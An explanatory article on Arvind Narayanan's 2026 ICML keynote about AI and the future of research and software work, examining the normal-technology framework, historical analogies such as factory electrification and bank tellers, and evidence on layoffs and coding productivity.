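# Arvind Narayanan's ICML 2026 keynote on what work remains for AI researchers

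## The talk, its audience and its three claims

*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is a keynote that Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, gave in Seoul on 9 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major annual meeting of AI researchers. It is about how people should prepare as AI becomes able to do more and more of their current work. Narayanan argued that AI's effects will unfold over decades, that no lab breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will still change radically. He then released his slides with a lightly edited transcript. The accompanying post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology came out under the same title on 13 July.

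ICML (2026) invited six speakers, including the economist Susan Athey and Aviv Regev, who runs research at the drug company Genentech. Much of the audience builds AI systems for a living. Google's researchers alone had more than 130 accepted papers at the meeting, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026).

Narayanan's background is in studying how technology affects society. He directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, led a project that uncovered how companies collect personal information on the web, and was among the first to show how machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes. He and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and then the essay on which the keynote is based, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity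 and the internet are, in contrast to hopeful or fearful visions that treat it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the essay the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book planned for 2027.

His research group evaluates AI agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. A coding agent, for example, can open a program's files, change them, run the program, read the error message and try again. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. Without a scaffold, a model can write a correction to a program but cannot apply it. Researchers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring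 rule, such as a hundred programming problems, each with automatic tests. An agent that solves seventy of them scores 70%, and this average success rate is its capability. Narayanan distinguishes capability from reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent performs. He told the audience that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs, and added, "Maybe that will happen."

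Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers or journalists might adapt to AI, but he said computer scientists had to face the question first. AI was advancing very rapidly in both software engineering and AI research, partly because of the nature of the work. In June 2026, Truex interviewed the journalist Jasmine Sun, who had written a widely shared New York Times essay about Silicon Valley's fears, for *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. Sun pointed out that public code repositories provide enormous amounts of training data, that most of what a programmer needs to know is in the code rather than in colleagues' heads, and that the job requires little physical presence or persuasion. The most important reason is that anyone can check whether code runs.

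That last property makes much of programming a verifiable task, one whose result a computer can check automatically and easily. For example, a computer can check whether a change made a program faster by timing the old and new versions. An open-ended task, such as choosing which scientific problem to work on for the next year, has no fixed measure of success, and judging the result takes expertise. AI research includes both kinds of task. Narayanan told the audience that AI was still much better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, and in November 2026 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described the gap as growing.

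Sun also concluded that people in AI overestimate how easily other occupations can be automated, because software is the only work many of them have done. If Sun is right, Narayanan's listeners had good reason to worry about their own jobs but less reason to extrapolate to everyone else's. Narayanan also warned them that he expects an even stronger political backlash against AI if researchers set no boundaries and simply accept that it will do much of their work.

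### The choice between wealth and skills

Early in the talk, Narayanan described two narratives that have run through the history of AI, one in which machines replace people and one in which they amplify what people can do. He accepted that a listener's view might fall between the two, but stressed that their practical consequences are very different. Someone who expects AI to do everything within a few years might sensibly build wealth before their skills lose their value, while someone who expects amplification should build skills, especially ones that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgement.

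He said many in Silicon Valley have taken the first path, and he mentioned the "permanent underclass" meme. As Sun explained it to Truex, the idea is that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, here meaning AI that can do everything a person can and more, the rich will rent machines instead of hiring workers. People will no longer be able to move up by earning wages, so they will stay in the class they are in. Sun called the phrase a meme and hyperbole, and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. But Sun often heard people in their twenties give it as their reason for taking a job. The vast majority of Sun's acquaintances in the industry also expected AI to increase inequality and reduce mobility.

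Narayanan's case for building skills depends on how much a person loses by choosing wrong. Someone who spends these years chasing money, and then finds that AI amplifies human work, has perhaps missed the best time in history to acquire the skills that would have been valuable. The talk has no matching account of the opposite mistake, building skills and then being replaced by AI, which a fair comparison needs to include. Let p be the probability of replacement, R the loss to someone who built skills and was replaced, and A the loss to someone who chased wealth in a world of amplification. Building skills is the better bet when (1 − p) × A is greater than p × R. At a 20% chance of replacement, it is the better bet unless R is more than four times A. Narayanan argued that A is large and that replacement is unlikely, but he did not estimate R.

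It could be very large. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, written just after the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, quoted estimates of what its employees would own at a valuation of $2 trillion:

| Year hired | Approximate number of people | Estimated wealth each |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 440–640 | $200–300 million |
| 2025 | 1,360 | $70–95 million |
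| 2026 | 3,000 | $10–20 million |

Smith estimates that the company was worth about 80% of that figure after its first days of trading, which still leaves the 2026 hires with roughly $8–16 million each. This company was exceptionally successful, and most people who set out to get rich from AI will have made far less.

Such a fortune might be worth even more in a world of replacement. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour makes the non-human parts of production, such as factories and data centres, more important relative to people. (The essay's main concern, ahead of inequality among humans, is that society would then have less incentive to care about humans at all.) Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarised a related argument from the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all labour,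 including founding companies, nobody can work their way up, and equally good AI investment advisers earn everyone the same rate of return. On this account, a person who enters that period with ten times a neighbour's capital keeps ten times as much indefinitely, however fast both fortunes grow, so the loss R is permanent.

Two replies point in the opposite direction. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* accepts the premise that AI does all work more cheaply than people, and argues that shareholders in that economy would produce nothing and command no army. The value of their legal titles would depend on the state's willingness to enforce them. States respect property today partly because expropriation discourages the people who create wealth, but machines would keep working for whoever took over. In a serious war, the state would seize the assets. This conclusion depends on human labour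 becoming entirely unnecessary, and the essay leaves open that people might still find productive work through comparative advantage.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks getting rich now decides a person's fate only in a "tiny shoreline" of futures between extinction and abundance for all. Even in those futures, he expects people who missed out to live very well.

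Both replies address the extreme case, where they weaken the argument for chasing money. They are much weaker in a middle case, where AI pushes down wages and mobility over a decade or two while courts, banks and property law function as before, which is close to what Sun's contacts expected. Savings would then matter a great deal, and the choice would be closer than Narayanan made it sound. The choice is also less exclusive than he suggested, because the laboratories that made their employees rich hire for skill, and people presumably learn a good deal by working there.

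### The three claims

Narayanan divided the talk into three parts, each with its own claim. He began with the normal-technology framework, a causal account of how AI capabilities affect the economy through products, early adoption and a slow reorganisation of work. Much of this is diffusion, the gradual process in which people and organisations adopt a technology and adapt to it. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. This is a large proviso, because even good evidence that AI has so far behaved like earlier technologies cannot reassure someone who expects a break in the pattern.

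Much of the argument therefore depends on the second claim. The discontinuity that most concerns AI researchers is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. A model that designs and trains its own successor would be an example, though Narayanan pointed out that people use the term for anything from automated trial and error to the replacement of every AI researcher. Several companies say they are racing towards RSI, and he takes them seriously. But he claims that neither RSI nor any other laboratory milestone would suddenly end human work.

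Many in the field expect RSI to lead almost automatically to AGI and then to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Narayanan noted that definitions of AGI fall into two main groups. The first requires AI to be humanlike across a range of cognitive abilities, and the second requires it to perform a range of economically valuable tasks. A system that keeps accounts and drafts contracts well but can't learn from its mistakes the way a person does might meet only the second definition. He treats RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another.

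The word "suddenly" limits this second claim, which is compatible with heavy job losses over twenty years. Near the end of the argument, Narayanan put the claim more strongly, telling the audience that there is no world in which a company's decision in a laboratory puts everyone out of work. He then said that the gradual future he hopes for is "not guaranteed". The more cautious wording fits his reasons better.

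The blogger theahura (2026) rejects the basis of the framework in *AI is not a normal technology*, reducing the dispute to whether AI can come to do everything a human can do, only better. If it can, the absence of jobs for humans follows almost by definition. theahura thinks no task is safe, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan would not accept that capability settles the matter. He places the main barriers outside the model, in things like regulation and the work of fitting AI into existing systems, so he can accept that AI will be able to do a great deal and still expect slow change. They disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI would clear those barriers by itself.

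Narayanan's third claim is that human roles will change radically. He expects technical skills to lose some status, because they tend to be verifiable, and effort to move from building AI systems to evaluating and steering them. He said that many researchers would be sad to see deep technical knowledge count for less. He ended with a hope he calls "co-superintelligence", in which people use AI to become far more capable while staying in control of it.

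Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. He agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as people gradually removed the obstacles to using them. He also accepted that in some distant future it may become impossible for people to stay ahead of AI acting alone. Two months before the keynote, in the abstract for a Stanford seminar, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Narayanan, 2026), he wrote that the automation of most cognitive labour was "worth taking seriously" and proposed studying what would remain scarce if it happened. He disagrees with those who forecast rapid replacement mostly about how fast it will happen and who will stay in charge.

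### Reception

There is little direct evidence of how the audience received the talk. The conference programme listed an overflow room with improved audio for Narayanan's hour, and he wrote afterwards that the reception had thrilled him. Machine Learning Times republished the newsletter post as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). One reader commenting on the original in AI as Normal Technology called the two narratives a false dichotomy, arguing that software need not keep its present form, whoever writes it. The same reader complained that Narayanan praised taste and judgement without explaining how people acquire them. Another, who works with large companies, expected AI to create plenty of work by exposing how badly many organisations are designed.

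Later responses mostly addressed the framework rather than the keynote. Narayanan discussed it in October on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whose notes describe the 2025 essay as "extremely influential". In November, Watters (2026) objected to the framing in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, remarks for a series on AI in education that treated the word "normal" as a rhetorical move. The same month, Kapoor and colleagues announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation that will study both AI's potential and the obstacles that slow its effects. The first item on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

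## Comparison with electricity and other earlier technologies

Narayanan's framework starts from how earlier technologies spread, which he divides into three phases. Invention is the scientific groundwork, such as discovering electromagnetism. Innovation turns that groundwork into things people can use, since people use electricity only through appliances. The last phase is diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor split in two for AI, making four stages. The transcript in AI as Normal Technology illustrates these stages with software engineering.

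The first stage is the development of methods and capabilities, as language models get better at writing code. Companies then turn this ability into products, in this case coding agents. During early adoption, users learn what the products are good for. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and accepts more or less whatever the model writes, and have since moved to more careful methods for serious software. The last stage is adaptation, in which firms, industries and laws change to suit the technology.

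Narayanan could only speculate about what adaptation will look like for software. If agents learn to write ten million lines of code without filling them with bugs and security holes, billions of people will have little reason to share one program. Each team could have its own, and companies might make their own software instead of buying it. He expects this stage to take decades and said it had not really started.

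In 2025, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference gave each stage its own yardstick and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | Experiments on how much a product improves people's work | Unreliability and the last details of making a product usable |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | Learning curves and safety |
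| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score therefore measures progress only in the first stage. The slides also describe a feedback loop in which slow adoption slows the technology itself, because models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn from use. Narayanan's example was self-driving cars, which took decades.

Adaptation is the hardest stage to speed up because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents its forecast as the median outcome they expect, without giving probabilities. Their main historical evidence that adaptation takes decades is the electrification of factories.

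### Electric motors in factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and how leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

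According to Narayanan, factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electric power without changing the rest of the factory. This "drop-in replacement" did not work. It took 40 years to work out that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, so owners could lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. He compared this failure with the current idea that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for employees.

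Devine's history supports most of this, but the early swap was a modest improvement rather than a failure. It saved money in small workshops and in mills that could bring in cheap water power from a distance. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Steam remained cheaper for most factories that needed a lot of power.

During the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of related machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could shut down one department while the others ran. The change typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the direct saving was small. The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.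 An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Even so, engineers were still defending the group system in 1926.

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, made this delay famous. As the newsletter Faster, Please! recounts, David used it to explain why computers had spread so widely without a visible effect on productivity.

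Electricity eventually had a large effect on productivity. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that output relative to labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Narayanan's figure of 40 years is therefore about right.

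The causes of the delay may not all apply to AI. David and Wright attribute much of it to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Power was also expensive until regional utilities cut their rates during the First World War. Neither obstacle has a close equivalent for a company that can start using a coding agent over the internet the same day. Companies adopting AI do still need to rethink how people divide and organise their work, which Narayanan stresses.

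The surge of the 1920s also had causes outside technology. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that the resulting changes in hiring and job design reinforced the gains from electricity.

Not every country needed 40 years. British industry started later, copied methods Americans had already worked out, and had caught up in its use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. Firms could likewise adapt to AI faster once a few have found a good way to organise around it. New firms also have no old arrangement to replace, so adaptation could be much faster in industries that are easy to enter than in hospitals or courts.

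David and Wright warned against using their analogy as a forecast. They thought it could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not how fast computers would spread. Similarly, electrification makes a delay of decades plausible for AI and explains how one can happen, but the length of the delay depends on decisions that people have yet to make.

### How fast people are adopting AI

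Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI enthusiasts even about how fast AI is spreading now. Enthusiasts often note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology is different from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, once the curious early users had signed up.

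Narayanan illustrated the difference in his 2025 slides. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. According to the slides, this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI is about 25% more productive than an hour without it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

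Electric motors took 16 years to reach a similar share of a few per cent, in 1899, whereas ChatGPT had been public for less than three years at the time of the 2025 figures. The comparison is loose because the motor figure measures power capacity and the AI figure measures working hours, but it suggests that the early stages of adoption have gone much faster this time. The 2025 figures also probably understate current use. Narayanan described the adoption of coding agents in the year before the keynote as particularly rapid.

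One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly an obstacle to adoption can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically when a question needed it, and use rose dramatically. A product update can't change a company's division of labour or a country's licensing laws in the same way, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster.

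### What happens to jobs when a task becomes cheaper

Narayanan also uses history to argue that automating a task can increase employment. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new tool lets each worker produce g times as much and the price falls in proportion. If the elasticity is e, customers buy g^e times as much, and the number of workers needed changes by a factor of g^(e − 1). Employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For example, if productivity grows tenfold, employment rises by about 60% with an elasticity of 1.2 and falls by about two thirds with an elasticity of 0.5.

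The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Narayanan mentioned the paradox but said he preferred to talk about the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. If the Jevons paradox applies to an occupation, the people in it keep their jobs, whereas rejecting the lump-of-labour fallacy implies only that people who lose their jobs may find others elsewhere.

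Farming, which Narayanan did not discuss, is a case where demand did not keep up with productivity. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, but people can only eat so much. Around 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and under 2% are now. Most of the farmers' children found other work, but anyone who had planned a career in farm labour was still right to worry.

Narayanan's own example is the cash machine, which made it cheaper for banks to run branches. Banks opened more of them, each still needed tellers, and teller employment grew. Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, and that the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. Banks therefore needed roughly 60% more branches to employ the same number of tellers.

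Banks did open many more branches, although deregulation also encouraged them to. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers held steady or rose slightly as ATMs spread, according to Conversable Economist (2015). The University of Michigan's Ford School gives a larger increase over a longer period, from just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010.

After 2010 the trend reversed. The Richmond Fed (2025) reported that the number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 and then fell by roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline in tellers since 2010 at nearly 30%, but it would be more than 40% if measured from a starting figure of 600,000.

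Oks blames the smartphone, because banking apps removed the reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines took over one task inside it. The chief economist of the investment company Vanguard made the same distinction in a 2026 Fortune commentary. The share of customers who named branches as their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

In the framework's terms, banks fitted the cash machine into their existing organisation, then adapted to the smartphone by reorganising around it. Tellers did well until that reorganisation, which complicates Narayanan's use of the example. If AI has not yet reached the adaptation stage, as Narayanan says, then steady employment today is weak evidence about what will happen when it does. The 2025 slides were more cautious on this point than the keynote, describing the internet as having "decimated" some professions while helping people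 in the vast majority of jobs.

Narayanan's other precedent is programming. Since the days of machine code, when programmers wrote the processor's numerical instructions directly, several waves of tools have each raised productivity almost tenfold. Over the same period, he said, employment in software engineering grew by a factor of roughly 10,000, because the amount of code worth writing grew even faster than productivity. The multiple is that large in good part because there were so few software engineers at the start, and much of the growth came from computers becoming cheap enough to put everywhere. The growth is still good evidence that demand for software has long been very elastic, but it can't show how much more software people will want or whether they will need engineers to get it.

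### Whether AI is different from earlier machines

The displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors were no use there. theahura argues that workers displaced by AI will have no such option, since AI could also do any new jobs it creates. The argument assumes that AI can do everything better than a human and that it ends up doing any job it does better, so each new set of jobs would also go to AI until people have none left. theahura makes an exception for goods that customers value because a human made them, but expects these to be a tiny part of the economy.

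The amount of work is not fixed, but the lump-of-labour argument leaves open who will do the new work. In the past people always did it, because every machine could do only a narrow range of tasks.

theahura expects critics to attack the assumption about what AI can do, but the assumption that the better worker always gets the job is also doubtful. Oks argues that employers should compare what people and AI produce together with what AI produces alone. As long as the combination does better, they have a reason to keep people, even if AI is superior at most individual tasks. theahura's induction also contains no dates. Each round of it requires companies to reorganise, regulators to agree and customers to accept the result, and these are the slow steps in Narayanan's framework.

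Organisations may adapt to AI faster than they did to earlier technologies. Oks, who does not expect mass job losses soon, concedes that AI differs from electricity and the steam engine because it can think and act by itself, and he expects its economic effects to arrive faster than theirs did. A capable agent might do much of the work of redesigning an office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The slowness of organisations is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a few years, but a much weaker reason to think that people will still be needed for them in the end.

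### The word "normal"

Watters objects to the framework for a different reason. Watters argues that calling AI normal presents it as the latest in a long line of mundane technologies. In Watters's view, this repeats a story in which technology always moves towards "progress", and which hides the people who make the decisions and the power they hold. Watters cites the historian David Noble, whose book *Forces of Production* examined industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers align themselves with owners and government agencies because they depend on both to practise their profession. Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote in Prospect that he was "deeply sympathetic" to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, was also worried by the word "normal".

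Part of this objection applies to the title more than to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own effects, and have written that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. Narayanan's 2025 slides advised people to worry about "unchecked capitalism" instead of superintelligence.

The history of electrification nevertheless gives Watters some support. David and Wright attribute its course partly to political choices about immigration, schools and the regulation of utilities. They also cite economic historians who found that the reorganisation of European industry, in which electrification was a key force, gave employers closer control over how fast and how continuously people worked. Narayanan mentions new labour laws and new ways of hiring and firing, but not who gained or lost from them.

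## Employment figures and studies of software work

If AI is going to replace workers, software engineering is a likely place to see it early, partly because few regulations stand in the way. In the talk, Narayanan rejected the simple inference that if agents make engineers ten times as productive, companies will need a tenth as many. He called this "completely contradicted by the data" and referred to an essay from the previous month, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). The essay argues that the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities reach some threshold.

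### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

The essay examines three rounds of layoffs from the first half of 2026. In February the payments company Block announced it would lay off 4,000 employees. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller and flatter teams, and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, reported very limited productivity gains from AI, turned down a 75% raise and quit.

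Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of new code. However, an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented-reality division, whereas a company replacing programmers with AI would presumably cut programmers everywhere. In May the software company Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the cuts to AI, but Intuit's chief executive denied the connection.

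Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they examined. These cases are good evidence that executives' explanations are unreliable, but they can't show that AI played no part. A company that is short of money still has to decide how many people it can manage without, and its expectations of AI may affect that decision.

In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, cited in the essay, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use. But 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. Still, an employee whose manager expects too much of AI is out of a job, at least until the company discovers its mistake. Some companies discover it early. Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise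 around AI agents that included cutting some teams by 60%, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news.

New York State requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by all the notices, or roughly 0.2%.

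Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting, since the label is ambiguous and ticking the box may carry more risk than leaving it blank. A bigger limitation is that the notices cover only dismissed workers. The essay calls layoffs the wrong signal. Dismissing experienced staff is expensive, hurts morale, and deprives the company of the knowledge people need to use AI well. A company that needs fewer engineers can instead hire fewer and wait for others to leave.

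The essay accepts that AI has indirectly led to job losses among some software workers. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, both laid people off after AI reduced demand for their services. Automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator, but new technology made others obsolete, such as the telegraph operator. The distinction between automation and obsolescence helps explain how AI affects employment, though workers can lose their jobs either way.

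### The Federal Reserve economists' estimate

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, look at total employment to avoid relying on companies' explanations. They define "coders" as people in occupations that require a lot of programming. This group includes software developers, database administrators and some scientists, and makes up about 3.7% of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and has grown by about 1% a year since.

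Some of this slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders, many of which had hired heavily during the pandemic. Crane and Soto estimated how fast the number of coders would have grown if it had kept pace with those industries. For each month they calculated Σ sᵢgᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of all coders who worked in industry i and gᵢ is the growth of that industry's other jobs. For example, if half of all coders worked in an industry growing by 4% and half in one shrinking by 2%, the expected growth would be 1%. After ChatGPT came out, the growth of coder employment relative to this benchmark fell by about 3.2 percentage points a year. The jobs least exposed to AI showed no comparable slowdown in most versions of the test.

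Over three years, the slowdown left roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been, from a base of about 5.7 million. Crane and Soto explicitly do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders will have found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding. A change in tax law also raised the cost of software development in 2022, and a statistical search dated the start of the slowdown to June of that year, five months before ChatGPT's release. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

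Whether this fits the phrase "completely contradicted by the data" depends on the claim. An occupation that grows by 1% a year is not shrinking to a tenth of its size, but someone who claims only that AI has reduced companies' need for engineers could cite the same estimate. The essay reports the slowdown and adds that the method misses self-employment, and so probably makes employment look weaker than it is. In the talk, Narayanan supported the phrase only with the layoff cases, and a listener could easily have concluded that the data showed no effect on employment.

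The data also can't properly test the inference Narayanan was rejecting, because that inference concerns what would happen if engineers became ten times as productive, and so far they have not.

Crane and Soto also applied their method to bank tellers. The number of tellers would have grown dramatically after about 1980 if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce, so the growth of banking apparently hid the effect of cash machines. AI could be affecting coders in the same way, in which case their jobs depend on demand for software continuing to grow.

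### The decide, execute, deliver model

Narayanan and Kapoor use a model they call a sandwich to explain why software jobs have survived. Its layers are "decide" (working out what to build), "execute" (design and coding) and "deliver" (testing, integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result). Engineers move back and forth between the layers, and all three require a deep understanding of the software and the organisation that uses it. For a program that schedules hospital operations, for example, someone has to find out which cases take priority and what happens when a surgeon is ill. An agent may then write the program in an hour, but someone still has to connect it to the patient records and answer for it when it fails.

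In the model, AI speeds up only the middle layer, execution, which Narayanan said was maybe one third of the work to begin with. If a project takes 30 days, of which 10 are execution, then instant execution reduces it to 20 days and the same team can complete 1.5 times as many projects. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). With s = 1/3, a tenfold speed-up gives a factor of 1.43, and the limit is 1.5. For output to rise tenfold, execution would have to be 90% of the work and become instant.

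The limit depends heavily on the one-third figure. A 2019 paper cited in the essay found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, which puts the limit between 1.1 and 2.6.

Even a 1.5-fold increase in productivity could greatly affect employment. If companies wanted only as much software as before, they could make it with a third fewer engineers. If prices fell in line with productivity and companies bought more software as a result, employment would fall by 18% with a price elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 8% with an elasticity of 1.2. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to be highly elastic. They note that a modern car runs about a hundred million lines of code, and that people now use AI to write small one-off programs that nobody would have paid for before.

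The calculation also assumes that the decide and deliver layers take as long as they did before. Narayanan thinks they are arguably expanding. If they took 50% longer, the entire gain from instant execution would disappear. Some evidence suggests that supervising agents takes a lot of effort. The essay cites a dataset of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in what developers saved. Developers who accepted code largely unsupervised introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of people working without AI. The developers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

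But AI may also shorten the outer layers. Willison (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a blog post recommending the essay of the same title, that AI also helps with deciding and verifying. If AI halved the time the outer layers took and made execution instant, output would triple. Willison, a prominent developer whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote on how exhausting it is to supervise agents, still considers deep human understanding the key to an engineer's value.

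Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once people can delegate a decision to AI, making that decision no longer gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so human effort moves to harder decisions. Software keeps getting more complex, and they see no end to this process. Their argument is a good reason to expect people to keep making decisions, but it doesn't establish how many people a company will need.

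The idea behind the model is forty years old. In *No Silver Bullet*, the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that some of the difficulty of programming comes from clumsy tools, which can improve, and some from the problem itself. Because it is hard to specify what a program should do, Brooks expected no technology, including AI, to make programmers ten times as productive.

### Code written and software released

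The best quantitative evidence for the model comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same period would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them might have been using AI privately. The study then measured how much more the adopters' output had grown than that of their matches 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

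GitHub records several kinds of output. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, a pull request submits finished changes for review, and a release packages a version of the software for users. AI coding tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task without supervision.

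| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | about 30% |

Accounts of the study differ because they use different parts of these results. MIT Sloan reports 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, which are the figures for commits and releases for all the tools combined. Quartz (2026) gives the effects of interactive agents alone, 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an eightfold increase in lines of code from interactive agents with the 30% increase in releases from all the tools. The increase in lines of code from all the tools is about seventeenfold,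 so the contrast is larger than they say.

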